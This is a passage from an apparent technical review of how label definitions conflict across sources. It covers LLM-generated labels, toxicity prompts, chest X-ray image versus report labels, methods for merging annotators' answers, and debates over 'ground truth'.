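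Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested something closer to a boundary dispute. Their model was a small text classifier that picks among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 examples from a language model, and with clean labels it scored 86.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered the score by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option that earlier models had most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, even though the correct label still outnumbered the wrong one by four to one. So with little data, a consistent minority of wrong labels may do substantial harm well before it matches the correct labels in number.

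Each figure comes from a single run. The confusable errors also differed from the random ones in two ways. They all went to one option, and that option was easy to mistake for the right one. Khan and Misri did not try sending all the errors to one unrelated option, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap. They also used the test examples to identify the confusable options, and this may exaggerate the gap.

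In the same paper, a language model from a different family checked the test labels and disagreed with 3.5% of them. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the same option that Khan and Misri had used for their confusable errors. This suggests that confusable errors are the more realistic kind, since disagreements seem to concentrate between neighbouring categories even when no one corrupts labels on purpose.

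### Contradictory answers in a language model's training text

A language model learns from writers who contradict each other, so it has to divide its probability among their answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, as a second source with its own definition would.

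A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. Krestnikov's model with 86 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, put 59.0% on it when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. The second figure fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters performed similarly, putting 54% to 57% on the correct solution against random errors and 49% to 51% against a false rule. The models therefore filtered out some of the random errors but almost none of the consistent ones. Replacing every name in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, such as every "France" with "Japan", also left models with no preference for the original text.

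The balance of sources strongly affected the results. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model gave it the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%. The model favored the majority rule, much as an ideal classifier would, but less consistently.

Krestnikov tried to separate consistency from learnability. In one experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and only the method of choosing among them varied. The correct answer received more than half the probability when the choice was random, but only 43% to 45% when it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule that a model can learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected, so these models did not adopt the false rule outright. They may have become less sure of everything. One false rule was also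 an exception, because the model favoured the correct solution over it by 55.6% to 44.4%. That rule altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, and Krestnikov does not know why the result differed.

The first version of Krestnikov's paper made stronger claims, including that models favour truth because correct answers are easier to compress. Its main measure compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten different errors. The correct answer is then ten times as common as any single error, so even a model that only copies frequencies will rate it as more likely in every comparison. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong answers, the pattern supporting the claim disappeared, and Krestnikov withdrew it in the later version. The 59.0% result had been 87.4% by the old measure.

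In earlier work, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a model can learn which source to rely on. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text contained definitions of these strings and, separately, questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

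The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions or answers, so nothing in the new text showed which definitions were right. The model later answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned something about each source and applied it to definitions it could not check. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small. It first became noticeable at a billion parameters, grew with model size, and vanished when the tags were right only half the time.

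That is an encouraging sign that a model might resolve conflicts between sources by itself, but the experiment has limits. It used artificial data, and its definitions said who a name referred to, not where a category ends. On questions that asked directly for the person's name, new definitions with a tag the model had never seen did even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. More importantly, a "reliable" source here was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. If source A supplied most of the labels in a pool, it would look reliable even if its definition was not the intended one.

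Stating a source's reliability in the prompt doesn't ensure that models use that information correctly either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told Gemma and Qwen models that a predictor had chosen a certain answer to a multiple-choice question and was right 0% of the time. Both models still moved towards that answer, when the information should have moved them away. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which put conflicting sources in the prompt, no model consistently used the trustworthy one. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favoured the last.

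### Nine models and five definitions of toxicity

In an online game, "you are awful at this" may count as toxic because it insults another player, but it is not hate speech because it doesn't target a group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses this example to introduce its main experiment. The experiment tests whether a language model labels such remarks by the definition in its prompt or by the one it learned in training.

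Casanova and colleagues ran nine models on five datasets that define their categories differently: hateful tweets, offensive tweets, game chat, comments on Fox News articles, and Jigsaw's toxic comments. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under several prompts. One prompt gave only the category's name. Others added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. Six gave a definition from another source. The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100.

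With only the name, the models agreed with the dataset's labels 80.3% of the time on average. Adding the matching definition raised this to 82.0%, and four examples raised it to 81.5%. With definitions from elsewhere, agreement averaged 80.3%, the same as with no definition. Software that searched for the best examples to put in the prompt did no better.

The paper's headline figure is a rescue rate of 34.8%. The rescue rate is how often a model was right under another prompt on texts it got wrong when given only the category's name. The 34.8% pools all the other prompts, including those with a wrong definition, so it doesn't directly measure how much the right definition helps.

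The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of how many errors the matching definition corrected. With only two possible answers, every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one. The matching definition changed 11.3% of answers and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, so it must have corrected about 6.5% of all answers and spoiled about 4.8%. Those corrections amount to a third of the original errors, close to the pooled rate. The overall gain was small because the new errors offset most of the corrections.

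Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The rescue rate was 51.8% for errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, and 20.8% for errors made with more than 90% confidence. Casanova and colleagues also showed six of the models their own earlier answers, then gave them examples, then the definition, and then asked them to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of a sample of errors, and 8.5% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

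The study concludes that the concepts a model learned in training limit what a prompt can do. But it counts any disagreement with a dataset's label as an error, and the label may not follow the dataset's own definition. For the Jigsaw comments, the prompt gave the published "and" definition, not the looser "or" version in Jigsaw's labelling scheme. If raters applied the looser rule, a model that followed the published definition perfectly would disagree with some of their labels, and no prompt containing that definition should correct those "errors".

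#### Does the model already share the definition?

To measure how close a model's concept of a category is to a dataset's, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to describe the category in its own words. They then scored how similar the description was to the dataset's definition using six sentence encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The average of the six scores is the model's definition-specific familiarity with that dataset.

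Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, including a sixth dataset added for this part, familiarity had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy when the prompt gave only the name. Much of that came from differences between the datasets. Jigsaw's comments, for example, had both the lowest familiarity and the lowest accuracy. Within a dataset, models with higher familiarity still tended to be more accurate. The partial correlation, which removes the differences between datasets, was 0.41, so familiarity accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive relationship.

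When the prompt included the matching definition, the partial correlation fell to 0.25 and could have been due to chance. This would be expected if writing out the definition makes up for some of what a model lacks. But the evidence is correlational and comes from only nine models. A more capable model might both describe toxicity better and label it better, without one causing the other. Casanova and colleagues say a proper test would use training to change a model's familiarity and nothing else.

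The measure may also miss the differences that matter most, because it compares how texts read rather than which cases they cover. Changing "and" to "or" in Jigsaw's definition would hardly alter its similarity score, but it would change the label of every crude joke among friends.

#### When the wrong definition scores better

The results for the six swapped definitions look odd. A definition of toxicity from gaming scored worst, at 76.4%. The Fox News definition of hate speech scored 82.6%, slightly higher than the 82.0% for the matching definitions.

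These averages cover different datasets, however. The Fox News average leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest to label, because a definition is not "wrong" for the dataset it came from. The gaming definition came from a dataset outside the five, so its average includes all of them. It would be fairer to compare each definition with the bare category name on the same datasets, and the paper gives the scores needed to do this for six of the models.

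| Swapped definition | Reported average, nine models | With the definition, six models | With only the name, six models, same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News hate speech | 82.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 81.9% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| Jigsaw toxicity | 81.1% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Game chat in the study (GameTox) | 79.6% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Hateful tweets | 78.5% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Other gaming dataset | 76.4% | 76.6% | 79.6% |

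In this comparison, the Fox News definition is hardly better than no definition. Averages that should match differ by up to 0.7 points between the paper's own tables, so only two definitions stand out. The GameTox definition improved results by about three points, and the other gaming definition worsened them by about the same amount.

Some swapped definitions helped on particular datasets. On the Fox News comments, accuracy was 72.3% with only the name and 78.4% with the definition from the hateful tweets. That definition is close to the Fox News one, since both require an attack on someone's identity, but it also explicitly says that insults and profanity without such a target don't count. The swap may have worked because it gave the models nearly the same rule in clearer words.

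On Jigsaw's comments, the models scored 70.5% with only the name and 77.4% with the definition of offensive language, which covers any profanity, insult or threat. Casanova and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Jigsaw's raters may have marked comments as toxic for being offensive, without considering whether anyone would leave the discussion. Or the offensive-language definition may be closer to what the models had learned, and so easier for them to apply. Accuracy alone can't show which is right. Someone would have to relabel a sample of the comments strictly by the published definition and see how many labels changed.

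Swapping in the two definitions of hate speech made the models flag 7 and 12 percentage points fewer texts than the matching definitions did, while swapping in the two broadest definitions made them flag 9 and 13 points more. The models' ranking of texts changed much less. AUC, a common measure of the chance that a model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, was 0.868 with the name alone, 0.864 with the matching definition and 0.849 on average with swapped ones. These averages again cover slightly different datasets, but they suggest that a new definition mainly makes a model stricter or more lenient. Like moving a cut-off, this works when one definition falls entirely within the other, but not when the two only partly overlap.

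The models were about as confident with a mismatched definition as with the matching one. Their confidence averaged 87.0% with the name alone, 88.1% with the matching definition, and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the swapped ones. A model can be correctly confident that "you are awful at this" is not hate speech when the platform wanted to know whether it was an insult. A user who sends only low-confidence answers to a human for checking will therefore not catch a wrong definition.

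### Definitions that are wrong on purpose

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, used plainly false definitions, whereas Casanova and colleagues swapped definitions that people really use. Mohammadi's team deliberately left out definitions on which experts might disagree. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B on four tasks. In one, e-SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In another, HateXplain, it classifies posts as hate speech, offensive or normal.

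In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues kept the label names but shuffled the definitions, so that "neutral" might have the definition of "contradiction". They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on e-SNLI and from 0.42 to 0.27 on HateXplain. The researchers take such drops as a sign that the models rely on the definitions.

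That conclusion depends on how they scored the shuffled runs, which the paper's main text does not specify. If they counted an answer as correct when it matched the original label name, a model that followed the shuffled definitions perfectly would average −0.2 on e-SNLI, so GPT-4's 0.74 would mean that it mostly ignored those definitions. If they counted an answer as correct when it matched the shuffled definition, the same 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 mostly followed them.

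In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote correct, slightly incorrect and completely incorrect definitions for each label. On e-SNLI, Llama-3 scored 0.36 with the correct definitions, 0.32 with the slightly incorrect ones and 0.08 with the completely incorrect ones. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the slightly incorrect definitions. It declined to answer when the definitions were completely incorrect, which is arguably the best response.

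The tie is worrying because GPT-4 apparently used the meaning of "entails" it had already learned instead of the definition it was given. The slightly incorrect version said that one sentence entails another if the second is possibly true given the first, when it should be necessarily true. Many neutral pairs meet this looser test, so a model that applied it literally would have changed many answers and lost points. Using the standard meaning helped here because the new definition was a mistake, but a user who wanted the looser meaning would have received answers based on the standard one, with no refusal or other sign that anything was wrong.

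Whether a definition helped depended on the task. On e-SNLI, all four models did worse with an expert's correct definition than with none, and GPT-4 fell from 0.86 to 0.80. On HateXplain, all four did better, though GPT-4 gained only 0.03. A written definition has more to add on HateXplain because the line between "hateful" and "offensive" varies from one dataset to the next, while entailment has a fairly standard meaning that appears often in training data.

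Labelled examples sometimes helped more than an expert's definition. On a task that sorts posts about mental health, Mohammadi and colleagues had each model write its own definitions from labelled examples similar to each post. All four models did better with these than with the expert's definition, and GPT-4's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Casanova and colleagues saw a larger effect when they repeated their test on irony and on subjective language. Average accuracy was 65.1% with only the category's name, 68.5% with a definition and 78.8% with four examples. Examples can show a model the rule that labellers followed, including parts that nobody wrote down. This helps the model match a dataset's labels, but it doesn't bring the model closer to the intended concept if the labellers followed the wrong rule.

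Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026. The toxicity study included no model newer than early 2025, and nearly all its tests were yes-or-no questions. All nine models had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so some of their resistance to new definitions of toxicity may be an intended result of that training. The 34.8% rescue rate describes those models and can't be assumed for current ones. A stronger model may well follow a written definition more closely, but this will lower its score where a dataset's labels depart from the definition.

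## Studies of people labelling the same examples

When a language model's answer differs from a dataset's label, either may be wrong, and an accuracy score can't show which. Comparing two datasets doesn't show this either, because their examples differ as well as their definitions. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people label the same examples more than once and changing one thing each time, such as who does the labelling, what evidence they see, or what question they answer.

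### One set of X-rays, two sources of labels

Many large chest X-ray collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, whose writers usually know why the patient came in. Other collections have radiologists label the images directly. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) obtained labels from both images and reports for the same 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with one frontal image and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the report or the patient's history, marking each category as negative, uncertain or positive. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants also labelled the reports without seeing the images.

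The main analysis covers four findings: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with something other than air, such as pus or blood), lung opacity (a broader term for any area that looks denser than it should), and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between "negative" and "positive" counts four times as much as one between either of them and "uncertain".

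When the two consultants labelled the reports for consolidation, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94. But the kappa between their report labels and the settled image labels was only 0.22 for one consultant and 0.24 for the other. Careless reading can't explain this gap, because two careless readers would not have matched each other so closely.

However, careless or inconsistent reading of the images might explain it. The same two consultants agreed at only 0.47 on consolidation when they read the images, and labels full of random errors can't agree closely with any others. A formula from psychological testing gives a rough estimate of this effect. If two sources measure the same thing with independent errors, the agreement between them should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For consolidation, that is √(0.94 × 0.47), or 0.66. The table applies the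 formula to all four findings, although kappa only approximates the correlation the formula uses.

| Finding | Two readers of the reports | Two readers of the images | Expected between reports and images | Observed between reports and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.40–0.43 |
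| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.54–0.56 |

Unreliable image reading therefore explains some of the gap for consolidation, but less than half of it. Observed agreement for consolidation is about 35% of what the formula predicts, compared with about 70% for the other three findings. For atelectasis, by contrast, most of the problem seems to come from reading the images.

However, the figure of 0.94 measures only how consistently two people read the same text, not how consistently radiologists write reports. Another radiologist might have described the same X-ray differently, but Fytas and colleagues could not measure this because each study had only one report. Even if the radiologists who wrote the reports were as inconsistent as the image readers, the formula would predict a kappa of about 0.46, twice the observed figure, so two different definitions remain the better explanation.

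The senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and traced many of them to the missing clinical history. Infection, fluid from heart failure and bleeding can all fill the air spaces, and radiologists often use the history to tell them apart. Without it, one reader may choose the broad label "lung opacity" where another chooses "consolidation". So "consolidation" in the reports means roughly what the radiologist concluded from everything known about the patient, while in the image labels it means what is recognisable from the picture alone. This review supports the statistical argument, but the same radiologist had settled the image labels, and the paper does not report how many disagreements had each cause.

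The two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. Of the 148 studies with a positive report label for consolidation, 55 also had a positive image label and 93 did not. In total, 106 studies had a positive image label, so about half of them had no positive report label.

Reports can also omit findings that are visible in the images. The settled image labels mark atelectasis as present in 165 studies, and for 123 of these the report label was not positive. But one consultant who read all 650 reports found only two that explicitly ruled atelectasis out, so nearly all of the 123 reports must have omitted it. The comparison treats an omission as negative. A radiologist who left out a slight collapse because it seemed unimportant would therefore produce a "negative" label without making a mistake.

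### Two sections of the same report

Two sections of the same radiology report can yield different labels. American radiology reports commonly have a Findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an Impression, which gives the conclusion. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the two sections separately for 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. The paper's text gives the average agreement between the two sets of labels as a kappa of 0.31, but the four scores in its table, which range from 0.20 for atelectasis to 0.45 for consolidation, average 0.34.

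The same author wrote both sections about the same patient, so differences in skill can't explain this. Some of the disagreement probably comes from omission, because an Impression is usually a summary. An enlarged heart, for example, is marked positive in 188 Findings sections but only 101 Impressions. Omission can't explain all of it, because pneumonia is positive in more Impressions (54) than Findings sections (36). Radiologists infer pneumonia from the image and the patient's illness, so it tends to appear in the Impression, where they draw conclusions. Of the two people who labelled the images alone, one marked pneumonia in five studies and the other in none. A developer who extracts "pneumonia" labels from these records gets a different category depending on which section the software reads.

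### What the choice of labels does to model rankings

Fytas and colleagues then scored 34 models on the Cambridge X-rays against each set of labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels.

These changes look large partly because many models were nearly tied. Against the image labels, the top model on consolidation had an AUC of 0.90, and one of the leaders against the report labels had 0.88. Against the report labels, the same two models had 0.77 and 0.81. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons. The second model had extra training on about 13,000 Cambridge X-rays with labels from their reports, while the first had none, so the second may have learned some of the hospital's reporting habits.

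The order of all 34 models was fairly stable. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, the rankings for consolidation correlated at 0.88 to 0.89, and those for pleural effusion at 0.96. The same model came first when results were averaged over the four findings, whichever labels the team used. The order changed most among ten models trained on images paired with text and then given the extra Cambridge training. Their two rankings for atelectasis correlated at only about 0.2. These ten include several of the best models, so a hospital choosing between them could easily pick a different one depending on the labels.

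Nearly all the models were trained on report labels, but for consolidation their average score was higher against the image labels (0.77) than against the report labels (0.71). A model given only the X-ray can learn the part of the reports' definition that shows in the image, but the part that depends on the patient's history looks like noise during training. Training on report labels therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the reports' definition.

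### Merging several labellers' answers

Developers who have several labels per example usually merge them into one. The standard methods all assume that each example has a single true label and that labellers who disagree with it are wrong.

Majority vote gives every labeller equal weight. It works well if labellers are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Two labellers who disagree have no majority, so Fytas and colleagues counted those cases as "uncertain".

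The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates how reliable each labeller is. It gives each labeller a table of error rates, such as the chance of writing "negative" when the true label is "positive". The algorithm begins with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate every labeller's table, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until the answers settle. If *p*ₖ is the share of examples whose true label is *k*, and πᵢ(*k*, *l*) is the chance that labeller *i* writes *l* when the truth is *k*, then

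probability that the true label is *k* ∝ *p*ₖ × π₁(*k*, *l*₁) × π₂(*k*, *l*₂) × …

Suppose 20% of X-rays are truly positive. A generous reader flags 90% of the positive X-rays and 20% of the negative ones, while a cautious reader flags 50% and 1%. If only the generous reader flags an X-ray, the chance that it is positive is 36%. If only the cautious reader does, the chance is 61%, but majority vote would treat the two cases alike.

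MACE, from 2013, models labellers more simply. It assumes that a labeller either gives the true label or guesses according to personal habit, and it estimates how often each labeller guesses. The Cambridge team also tried two fixed rules, one that counts a finding as positive if either reader does and one that counts it only if both do. This table gives each method's agreement (kappa) with the senior radiologist's settled labels.

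| Method | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Positive if either reader says so | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Positive only if both say so | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Majority vote looks better here than it is because it labels every disagreement "uncertain". Its kappa for atelectasis ranges from 0.14 to 1.00, depending on whether an "uncertain" counts as a match.

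One consultant marked atelectasis in 44 images and the other in 165. The settled labels have the same totals for negative, uncertain and positive as the second consultant's, so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that consultant throughout. Dawid–Skene scored about the same as the rule requiring a positive from both readers, which suggests that it treated the second consultant's extra positives as errors. MACE scored the same as the rule requiring a positive from either reader. With only two readers, the labels alone can't show whether one is too cautious or the other too generous. MACE scored higher because its labels happened to match the senior radiologist's preference.

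A neural network trained on the settled labels reached a kappa of 1.00 for atelectasis, probably because it only had to learn to copy the second consultant.

Merging can also hide a difference in definition between two people. On the MIMIC-CXR images, one radiologist marked 181 cases of consolidation and 23 of lung opacity, while the other marked 40 and 150. Their totals are similar, at 204 and 190, which suggests that they often saw the same abnormality and gave it different names. Fytas and colleagues ran every method except the neural network on one finding at a time. Run this way, a method can detect that the radiologists disagree about consolidation and that they disagree about opacity, but it can't detect that one calls consolidation what the other calls opacity.

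Merging the image labels also did not bring them closer to the reports. Fytas and colleagues compared four sets of merged MIMIC-CXR labels with labels from the Findings sections, and the average kappa was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all four. The choice of merging method made almost no difference because every method combined judgments of what the image shows.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

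A developer needs to know where disagreement comes from to decide whether merging makes sense. Chew and colleagues, who model a label as the sum of a true value and several kinds of error, tried to estimate these parts from real data. They used 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and had each written a reason. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without being told whose they were.

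Chew and colleagues fitted three statistical models to these data. In the first, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus, and in the second, if the labeller later rejected it. The third predicts whether a reviewer will accept a label. The figures in the table are standard deviations in log-odds, so a larger number means the source matters more.

| Source of variation | Label differs from consensus | Labeller rejects own label | Reviewer accepts a label |
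|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Labeller | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Labelling round | 0.22 | – | – |
| Reviewer | – | – | 1.08 |
| Particular pairing of labeller and reviewer | – | – | 0.48 |

Errors depend mostly on the sentence when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely on the person when measured against that person's own later judgement. Ambiguous sentences had nine times the odds of a label that differed from the consensus, although this is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the labelling patterns. Yet people were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous sentences than on others. They seem to have settled on a reading and kept to it, as someone with their own definition of the category would.

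Reviewers also differed in strictness. An average reviewer accepted a typical label about 90% of the time. By the model's estimates, a reviewer one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%, and one standard deviation more lenient, 97%.

Chew and colleagues conclude that these data fit individual truths better than one shared truth, but their test supports this less strongly than they suggest. Under that test, if truths are individual, labels should vary far more between labellers, and between particular pairings, than between sentences. In the third model, sentences account for more variation than either. The large figure for reviewers could also reflect how demanding they are rather than how they understand the task. All these estimates are uncertain because the study had only four people. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people can agree consistently because they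 share a shortcut or the same training.

Statistical models like these need data that most projects never collect. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, looked at what labelling teams do instead, by reviewing 132 papers and interviewing ten researchers in North America who had worked on such teams. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

- Error means that a labeller did not follow the instructions. Retraining or feedback can help.
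- Ambiguity means that the instructions do not determine the answer, so someone has to rewrite them.
- Impossibility means that the example itself lacks the necessary information.
- Subjectivity means that the answer depends on the labeller's values or beliefs.
- Identity means that the wrong kind of labeller did the work, as when an AI system answers questions meant to reveal human preferences.

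Labelling consolidation from an X-ray alone is often impossible if the goal is the diagnosis a doctor would reach. Better instructions would not help the image readers, because the information they lack is in the patient's history. A definition mismatch doesn't fit neatly into any of the five problems, since it can arise between two sources that have none of them.

Most of the interviewees measured agreement between labellers and tried to make it high, even though several knew that high agreement doesn't show that labels are correct. Trying to raise agreement can change the definition. One interviewee's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including references to a woman wanting sex. Lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt each other, so labellers could not agree whether one exchange contained three references or one. The team switched to labelling longer passages,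 which raised agreement. But a passage with several references now counted once, so the labels no longer recorded repetition within a passage. The interviewee pointed out that hearing a claim five times affects a listener more than hearing it once.

Having people label the same examples again some weeks later is cheap and could help separate careless labellers from those who have their own definition. Careless labellers will often change their answers, while those with a consistent private rule will mostly repeat them. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported doing this. One interviewee had never heard of anyone doing it. Ten interviews can't show how common any of these habits are, but they show how a definition can change without anyone intending it.

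### Facts and rule violations

People can also label the same example differently, even with the same evidence, when the question changes. For example, a developer who wants software to enforce a block of flats' ban on aggressive dogs could ask people whether the dog in each photograph looks aggressive, and count every "yes" as a violation. Or the developer could show people the ban and ask whether each dog violates it. Logically, the answers should match.

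Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this assumption and found that it does not hold. People labelled objects differently when they answered a factual question than when they judged whether the objects broke a rule based on the same facts. Models trained on the two kinds of label made significantly different judgements. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the kind of label can affect a model's performance more than factors that get far more attention, such as dataset size.

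Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, said in an announcement by MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science that these models don't even reproduce the biased human judgements that critics often worry about. She explained that people would have labelled the features differently had they known that the labels would feed into a judgement.

This may be because people deciding on a violation think about the consequences and want clearer evidence before someone has to give up a dog. The factual labellers could all agree that a dog looks aggressive and still not think that its owner had broken the rule. The same problem can arise with toxicity labels when raters describe how a comment reads and a platform uses their answers to decide what to delete.

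Judgements of violation are clearly the right labels for predicting what a human judge would decide, but the result doesn't mean that they are always better. Someone who thinks that human judges are too lenient, or favour some people over others, might prefer to collect facts and apply the rule mechanically. That is a legitimate choice, as long as nobody then describes the model as reproducing human judgement.

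### How far people share everyday concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of its meaning across the population. They asked people how similar various things are and which features those things have, then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern. To account for patterns missing from their sample, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those nobody has seen yet. Instructions for labellers usually leave common words undefined, on the assumption that everyone means the same by them.

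Their participants were also mostly unaware of this, and tended to believe wrongly that other people shared their version. People who write labelling instructions have no reason to define a word if they think it has one obvious meaning, and labellers who think the same have no reason to ask what it means.

The number of versions of a concept probably overstates how often labels would differ. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or a sparrow and still label every photograph of a penguin correctly. Marti and colleagues measured associations and features, but a label depends only on where the category's boundary is, so different versions will produce different labels mainly for unusual examples near it.

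Shared words may also bring people's concepts closer together. *Mind Melds: Verbal Labels Induce Greater Representational Alignment* (2024) illustrates this with colours. People who sort colours using common names such as "blue" and "red" will produce more similar arrangements than people who sort without them, though they may still disagree about some shades.

### Whether any labels are simply true

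Machine learning researchers call the labels they test a model against the "ground truth". In an ICML conference paper, *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that the phrase is misleading because someone always chooses what to measure, which categories to use and whose answers count, and different choices would have produced different labels.

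Even labels for physical properties can depend on what evidence was available. One group of researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if one image showed the spot before the impact and another showed it afterwards. A crater formed last year in a place with no earlier image was therefore "not fresh". The creator of a popular dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were. A model that fits these labels perfectly learns the category "poisonous or not known to be safe".

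Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that experts can supply the true label by arguing that experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. They also argue that more data won't remove the element of choice, because someone must choose how to collect and label it. They accept that documenting these choices takes work, but think people need the documentation to know where a model can be trusted. They recommend building several sets of labels for the same problem and testing models against each, as Fytas and colleagues did.

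Some definitions are better than others. People choose where to draw the line, but a poisonous mushroom makes people ill however it is labelled. The mushroom dataset's definition treats unknown species as poisonous. This suits someone deciding what to eat, who at worst misses a meal, but it would badly mislead a chemist looking for new toxins.

Högberg and colleagues make a similar point about another Mars project. Its researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%. Fewer categories leave fewer chances to be wrong, so the higher score doesn't make the five types a better description of Mars. Which set is better depends on its use. The five-type model, though more accurate, won't help mission planners choose a landing site if they need a distinction that it erases.

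The choice between image and report labels also matters more for some findings than for others, as the Cambridge X-rays show. For pleural effusion, which is easy to recognise without the patient's history, the two sets of labels agreed moderately well and gave almost the same ranking of the models. For consolidation, Fytas and colleagues consider image labels more suitable for testing whether a model can detect what is visible in an X-ray, and report labels more suitable for testing whether it matches the conclusion of a radiologist who knows the patient's history.

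## Tests of models on other datasets that use the same label name

Few research teams can pay specialists to label the same X-rays twice, so most look for conflicting definitions indirectly, by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another that uses the same label names. If a model recognises "pneumonia" in one hospital's X-rays but fails on another's, the two hospitals may mean different things by the word.

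Two hospitals may also mean the same thing by a label but use different X-ray machines. Moving to a second dataset changes the inputs and the labels at once, and both changes affect the test score. The adaptation bound has a separate term for each change, but researchers can't determine both from one score. The value of these studies depends on the extra comparisons researchers make to separate the two causes.

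### Eighteen shared labels for chest X-rays

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that chest X-ray models fail in new hospitals because the labels change, not because the images do. Earlier attempts to make such models work across hospitals had assumed that an X-ray would get the same label anywhere.

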